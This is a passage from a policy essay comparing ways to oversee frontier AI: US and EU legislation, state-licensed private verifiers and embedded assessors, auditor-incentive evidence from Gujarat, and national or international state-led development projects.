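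The July text would also make it hard for the regulator to act on what it learned. A new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes private verification and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, before a catastrophe is imminent.

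Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it, alone of the three, as a full licensing regime, and they see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Private organisations would do the verification, but a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so delay would hurt the developer rather than the government.

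The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Jacobs, fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

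The draft would turn CAISI from a voluntary tester into something close to a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute advised Britain against combining testing and regulation in this way. The advantage is that the people with regulatory power would have run the tests themselves, but companies may become more guarded with testers who can restrict them.

Government testing also requires many more public employees. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The small number of companies makes this plausible, but each may be using several models internally.

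The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, has the clearest provisions on funding and pay. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from a current appropriation of $15 million, and let it pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal salary scale, according to a Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. None of the nine sections in the official summary of the July FRONTIER Act deals with funding or salaries. The July text does provide for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on which verifiers to license, and it requires applicants to list their staff's technical qualifications.

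Other members of Congress have proposed different arrangements. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover that breach because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Under her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), charter fees would fund a new authority to manage testing. The FDA also charges the companies it reviews, which gives it a steadier income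 but makes it partly dependent on them.

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party's Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes, and AP notes that he has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

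### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, its term for a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider can dispute the classification by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

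The Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, can demand documents and test results under Article 91 of the Act. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also trigger an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert about a risk.

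Article 93 gives the Commission the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before using this power, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A company that refuses access or ignores a request also risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Providers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

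The European system is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to drug approval, because a model stays on the market until officials have grounds to restrict it. But the Commission can act before a catastrophe is imminent, and it can investigate before deciding whether to restrict a model.

### Legal safeguards against delay, error and abuse

Critics fear that an agency would take too long, and supporters usually answer with deadlines. Legislators who set a deadline also need to decide what happens if the agency misses it. If approval is then automatic, as it was for drugs before 1962, an understaffed agency will let through models it hasn't examined. If the model stays blocked, the developer has to wait because the agency lacks staff. Legislators could compromise by allowing a limited release when time runs out, provided that the developer keeps control of the weights and can still withdraw the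 model.

Published standards can reduce error and arbitrary treatment, since a developer can prepare for a known threshold and challenge a decision that departs from it. But a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. An agency could publish the dangers it tests for, the level it considers unacceptable and the kind of evidence it expects, while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do. It would need its own specialists to write new questions as the old ones leak.

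The American Constitution may also limit licensing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. Whether it also covers a model's weights or answers is unsettled. If it does, a ban on release could count as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, which courts rarely accept. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor carried the burden of proof, any restraint before a court became involved was brief, and the court ruled promptly.

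The July FRONTIER Act has similar protections. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would be more exposed to a free-speech challenge, because it restricts every covered model before anyone has found a danger.

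Judges can check whether an agency followed its procedures and explained itself, but they are poorly placed to assess a biological or cyber evaluation. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but it left room for deference on facts. Judicial review therefore works best when the agency has real specialists and a full written record. If the agency has few specialists, a court may defer to expertise the agency lacks.

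Another worry is that one official would hold too much power. The American proposals give much of the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whose department also promotes American business. The argument for an agency relies on experienced staff with secure careers, but under this design the president's appointee could overrule them. The July FRONTIER Act would limit federal power by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out a repeat of the June export controls on those grounds. Congress would also receive every order.

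Drug regulation offers a precedent for an appointee overruling the specialists. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency. A federal judge compared her decision with the scientific record, called the decision politically motivated and in April 2013 ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The FDA's written reasoning made the interference easy to see, but the correction took 16 months, and frontier developers often replace a model sooner than that.

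## The case for private verifiers licensed by the state

A public agency that tests every frontier model needs a large technical staff, and a political appointee may still overrule it. Supporters of private verification would instead have private organisations check the developers, while the government licenses those organisations and withdraws the licence from any that do poor work. Officials would need to understand a handful of verifiers rather than every new model, and most of the experts could work outside the civil service, with its fixed pay scales and slow hiring.

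### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed this arrangement for AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They began by pointing out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on everything it funds. Most of the people designing rules in government also had little training in computing. Clark and Hadfield wanted to make regulation a business that engineers and investors would choose to enter.

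In this design, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver, because the government sets that for all of them.

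Licensing private verifiers gives the government access to knowledge that it can't easily hire, though developers gain little except a choice of regulator. Much of the expertise on AI's dangers is inside the companies, and Clark and Hadfield imagined a laboratory's safety team leaving to found a regulator. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act, on the grounds that verification would become a separate field and attract engineers and security researchers. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report each other's cheating, which would help officials who might not spot it themselves.

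Clark and Hadfield thought a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Most of this saving disappears at the frontier, where there are only about five leading laboratories. They also warned that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were building a given type of AI. A verifier with one large client could hardly afford to lose it. Officials would still save some work, because reading a verifier's report and repeating parts of the assessment takes less time than doing all of it.

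### A voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system of private oversight that developers may choose to join. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private verification. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit participating developers once a year. The law would limit the scheme mainly to physical injury and loss of property, but the private bodies would decide what counts as adequate care. Elected officials would therefore have less control over the goals than in Clark and Hadfield's design.

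A certified developer receives a safe harbour, which means that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue the developer for damages. The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball expects private and philanthropic money to be available for the certifying bodies.

A developer that breaks the standards can lose its certificate. If a certifying body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses the safe harbour. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax body, since a disaster caused by another of that body's clients could expose the company to lawsuits. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It may be too blunt for a small industry, because a commission would hesitate to revoke a licence if that stripped most of the leading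 developers of protection at once.

Ball notes that the American and British testing institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able staff, so he does not count hiring among government's special weaknesses. He worries more about government's tools, because checking advanced AI will probably require advanced AI, and agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also underfund an agency even when both parties support it. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which works with outdated computer systems. Developers might also share more with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use the information against them.

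### Verification in American bills

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill, would have CAISI license the verifiers and let it charge fees to them and to large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The verifiers would examine whether a company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these checks would be compulsory, start within a year of enactment and recur every six months, and that CAISI could order extra ones to validate earlier findings.

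Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors later split up the draft and that its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives describes how a verifier would get and lose its licence. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its methods and how it would keep them up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the industry.

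The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified fell short of the safety standard. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. But the bill weakens another incentive, the threat of lawsuits, by protecting verifiers from suits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main penalty for a verifier that was merely careless would be losing its licence.

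Some states have gone further than Congress, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. A California bill closer to Ball's plan offered developers a shield from liability, but it failed.

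### Auditors without a licence

The companies have promised outside checks sooner than any of these bills could require them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies must choose their auditors a month before those standards are due, and no public body licenses them to do audits.

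Two AI companies have also admitted embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Earlier testers usually had much less access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testing a model reveals little about how the company trained it or handled earlier failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a brief audit of one system to continuous checks that would withstand deception.

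On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that it withholds the architecture details because it fears leaks from assessors who may also work for competitors, though it says it will try to share these details when the stakes justify it.

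METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents. This makes it harder for Anthropic to claim confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding, because readers would at least learn that METR disputed the redaction.

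Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Those in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can therefore block findings on biosecurity, where outsiders' knowledge of biology matters most.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations brings in more kinds of expertise, but they may miss a problem that spans two scopes. Because METR works with both companies, a flaw in its methods could affect both sets of findings.

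Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave important areas unreviewed. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal powers that bank examiners have as employees of the state.

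### When the client chooses the verifier

The central objection to private verification is that a verifier that depends on a developer for income will avoid upsetting the developer. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the main flaw in the current proposals, since developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Clark and Hadfield recognised the danger and discussed two failures of mixed public and private oversight: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the American aviation regulator's delegation of safety work to Boeing.

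The best experimental evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

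The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also did back-checks, in which they repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors in the treatment group earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

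Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot). Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

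The auditors who worked in both groups during the experiment reported more truthfully under the new rules but continued to understate pollution under the old ones. They evidently knew how to take a correct reading, so their false reports came from their incentives rather than a lack of skill. This suggests that testing AI verifiers for technical competence before licensing them would not be enough to make them honest.

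The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. The table compares the conditions in Gujarat with two of the AI arrangements.

| Condition in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act, July text | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No; the developer hires a licensed verifier | No; Anthropic chose METR |
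| Fixed fee from a central pool | No | No pool, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments |
| Back-checks on a random sample | In part; officials can order a repeat assessment | No |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No | No |

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which they meter use), and an assessor that needs a company's cooperation for its next study may still hesitate to offend it. The July FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make payment depend on the result of the annual compliance audit, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to later regulations. Even a fixed fee would not remove the conflict if the developer could hire a different verifier the following year.

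Publishing the record of a review can help. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and published two versions of its review, one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An appendix described the differences between the two versions, so readers could see how METR's judgement changed along with the company's text. In Gujarat, by contrast, only the back-checks revealed how many of the reports were false.

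Back-checks would be harder in AI. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. The FRONTIER Act requires weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could disagree on the result. A second team could still repeat the individual tests behind the judgement if the developer kept the exact version of the model and the first verifier recorded its methods in full.

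Legislators could copy other parts of the experiment more easily. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, a central fund run by an independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors. Because there are so few developers, the fund could rotate teams among them, though each new team would need months to learn how a company works. A bill in the New York State Senate would let the state bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier. Such a ban would keep staff from using audits to seek jobs with the developers they assess.

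The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would want to assess it accurately. But insurance, like liability, works least well for the largest harms, and catastrophic risks from AI may be too rare to price. Uncertainty about lawsuits can also make insurance unaffordable or sometimes unavailable, as it did for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and others in the 1980s, according to Ball's history of American liability law.

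### What the supervisor must still understand

A government that delegates testing still has to decide whether a verifier does good work. Clark and Hadfield proposed judging verifiers largely by results, which works when failures are frequent. A self-driving car company, for example, builds up an accident record within months. But a verifier of frontier models might do careless work for years without a catastrophe, so the absence of one doesn't prove that its work is good. The supervisor would have to judge the verifier's methods instead, which requires people who know how evaluations go wrong.

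The government would also need to catch false reports often enough to deter them. Suppose a verifier gains *G* by giving a client an undeserved pass and would lose *L* if the government found out and revoked its licence. If officials re-examine a share *r* of all reports and recognise a false one with probability *d*, the verifier's expected loss is *r* × *d* × *L*. A verifier that cares only about money will cheat whenever *G* is larger than this expected loss.

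If officials re-examine one report in five and recognise a quarter of the false ones, a verifier that files a false report has a 5% chance of being caught. To deter it, its licence must be worth more than 20 times what it gains by cheating. Better specialists who recognise four in five false reports raise the chance to 16%, so a licence worth a little over six times the gain is enough. If officials cannot recognise any false reports, re-examining more of them will not deter cheating.

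The government could manage with a small number of specialists. The July FRONTIER Act requires a report on each of the largest developers at least every six months, so there would be about ten routine reports a year for five developers, and officials could repeat the assessments behind two of them. They could also check the reports against later events. The bill gives developers 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and officials could then see whether the verifier had noticed the weakness beforehand.

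Other parts of the job resemble the regulation of doctors or accountants more than computer science. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that bodies overseeing AI assurance providers regularly assess their competence, keep public registers of members and publish disciplinary decisions. The supervisor would also have to investigate verifiers' funding and personal ties. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded an institute that promotes independent audits. Fortune (2026) reports that its funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company, as well as current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives. An official would have to decide whether a verifier with similar donors was independent enough for a licence.

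Delegating to private verifiers helps the government least in an emergency. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about a verifier's warning but can suspend the model without the Under Secretary's agreement. If the developer disputes the verifier's finding, someone in government has to work out which side is right, perhaps within days. The verifier can't settle the question because its own report is in dispute.

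## The case for state-led development

When a developer and its verifier disagree about a dangerous model, the official who has to decide which is right usually hasn't seen the training or the failures along the way. Supporters of state-led development want the government to own, direct or partner in the project from the start. Its staff would then know the model because they had worked on it, and nobody would need to persuade a company to hold it back.

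### Why a government might take over the work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state-led development in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. This was mainly a forecast, and he wrote that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. As of early December 2026 the government had not started such a project, but most of his reasons for wanting one don't depend on the date.

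Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that a private company could protect them once a foreign intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives some support for this. It reports that no company had reached level three of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND had defined for AI companies. Level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but resisting a determined state takes level four or five. Companies would also struggle to impose such measures alone, because American employers generally can't turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it.

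*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this claim. But a government can help protect a company without owning it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that government cybersecurity agencies should test private laboratories' defences by attacking them, and should share intelligence with the laboratories. The threat of theft justifies a takeover only if companies refuse this help or it proves inadequate.

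Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving a weapon-like technology under the command of a chief executive. He argues that courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. (OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days.) *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that if AI becomes a component of thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology.

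A single project could also pause to investigate a worrying test result without losing customers to a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve this during a rapid advance, when the situation might change every week. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are less sure of the benefit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) They think regulation could slow all the companies together, and that competition gives each company a reason to examine its rivals' systems. Merging the American projects might also lead China to merge its own and try harder to steal the results.

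State-led development could also narrow the competence gap. A government that trained its own models would learn which runs failed, which safety measures the engineers dropped, and how much a reassuring test result depended on the set-up. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, which the American government developed itself while understanding the science. But officials learn only from work they do or follow closely. If a contractor's engineers train the model, a government that owns the project may still need the contractor to explain it.

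### Who would employ, decide and check

Proposals for state-led development follow four broad patterns, which give the state very different amounts of knowledge and control.

| Pattern | Who employs the researchers | Who decides on release | Who checks the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government or its contractors | The president or an appointed head | Congress and the courts |
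| International laboratory | The laboratory | Its management, within rules set by member states | Member governments |
| Allied partnership | Companies under contract | The US government, after consulting allies or winning their votes | Allied governments |
| Gradual control of companies | The companies | The companies, increasingly with government consent | Congress and the courts, case by case |

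### A national project

Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes cloud computing companies. He does not expect researchers to become soldiers or civil servants. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would develop civilian products freely once the most dangerous period was over. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would be.

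The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want public ownership for a different reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee their research, as it does at the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. It looks unlikely that investors will abandon Anthropic, whose share sale in November 2026 was the biggest ever, according to the Associated Press.

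Their plan would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave, so the government could lose the expertise it had just acquired. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down. The state could seize the weights and the computers, but the engineers who know how to make the next model could resign.

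Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them without payment would meet strong legal and political resistance, and the US government has little recent practice at running such enterprises. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the government's main scientific programme for AI, the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy announced in late 2025 to connect AI systems with its national laboratories' supercomputers. One of the mission's architects compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but it aims to double scientific productivity within ten years rather than to run AI companies.

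### An international laboratory

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because accelerators had become too expensive for one country. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" see the same problem in the cost of computing. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years and leaders who can quickly attract talented researchers.

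On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a smaller version, the European Future AI Initiative, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of the participating states will hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out computing time. The expected start is the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

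The organisers expect to raise just over €1 billion in the first phase, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven countries are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 graphics processors continuously. Belfield thought a leading training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of processors. The laboratory therefore can't compete on size, but it plans to study models of the physical world and new training methods instead of building another chatbot.

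The founders haven't decided how the laboratory will publish its models or their weights. The European Commission supports the project and also enforces the AI Act, so it might one day have to judge a model it helped create. Belfield sees another difficulty with the comparison to CERN, which can include rival powers because its physics has few military uses. In Belfield's view, a joint American and Chinese laboratory for frontier AI would be neither feasible nor desirable.

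### An allied partnership

Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies receive access and subcontracts in proportion to what they pay. The US government would make the final decisions about AI, but allies could withdraw if they objected. This option would give them some influence because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

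He ranked this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. The national project came last for peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a national project could protect the weights best and also frighten other countries most, whereas Aschenbrenner treats security and peacefulness together.

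Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project in which allies of the United States would have formal votes. The design borrows from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners established in 1964. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Releasing a model would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding countries, so the United States could veto a release but could not force one.

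MacAskill also wants technical protection in case the United States ignores the treaty. If the cryptography proves feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. All the founders' leaders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. MacAskill tentatively prefers this project to the alternatives but worries that it could be slow, make poor decisions and concentrate power. Competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables led to the privatisation of Intelsat itself in 2001, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts.

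### Gradual control of private companies

A government can gain much of this control without owning anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely sequence for the United States. Officials first require information, then attach conditions to releases, and later draw the companies into classified work with security clearances and priority access to chips and power. They would nationalise the companies only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. China already has so many ways to steer its companies that it has less need to seize them, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

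Contracts give the government only modest financial influence. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Excluding a company can do more damage than the loss of the contract, because other defence contractors may also stop using its models, as some did during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Security clearances give officials a different kind of control, letting them decide who works on a classified model without employing anyone.

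The main emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand safety test results from developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service, though jhallard notes that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. Belfield points out that the act is designed for placing orders, which is very different from running a laboratory.

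The newest proposal is for the government to own shares in AI companies. If passed, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and give the public voting rights and seats on their boards. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump was also open to government stakes, days after Sanders announced the bill in June. Trump's model appears to be the government's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel, which bought about 9.9% of the company without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

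A stake of that kind would give the government a share of the profits but no say over releases. It could weaken supervision, because delaying a model would reduce the value of the government's shares. David Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said in September that he hoped the government would not take stakes, as BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports.

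Gradual control is the easiest of the four patterns to adopt because it needs no new institution, but it leaves responsibility unclear. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies under four officials from different agencies, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). It doesn't build models, so it gives officials influence over the companies without the knowledge that comes from building them.

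### How the Manhattan Project found its scientists

Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The history is still useful, partly because it differs from the popular version. The American government did not understand the atomic bomb at first. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a uranium committee that achieved little. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and that in 1941 the committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible.

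Progress came after Roosevelt put scientists in charge of wartime research. Vannevar Bush, an engineer with direct access to the president, and James Conant, a chemist, could judge the British evidence and had the authority to act on it. They relied on contracts with universities, and the Army kept using contracts when it took over the bomb project in 1942. The University of Chicago ran the laboratory where Fermi built the first reactor, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford.

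J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, personally recruited many of its physicists from universities and other war research. The Army had planned to put them in uniform, but prominent recruits objected and the laboratory stayed under civilian management. Refugees from Europe and a British team supplied expertise that the government could not have trained Americans in quickly enough. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the reactor, so a strict citizenship rule would have excluded him.

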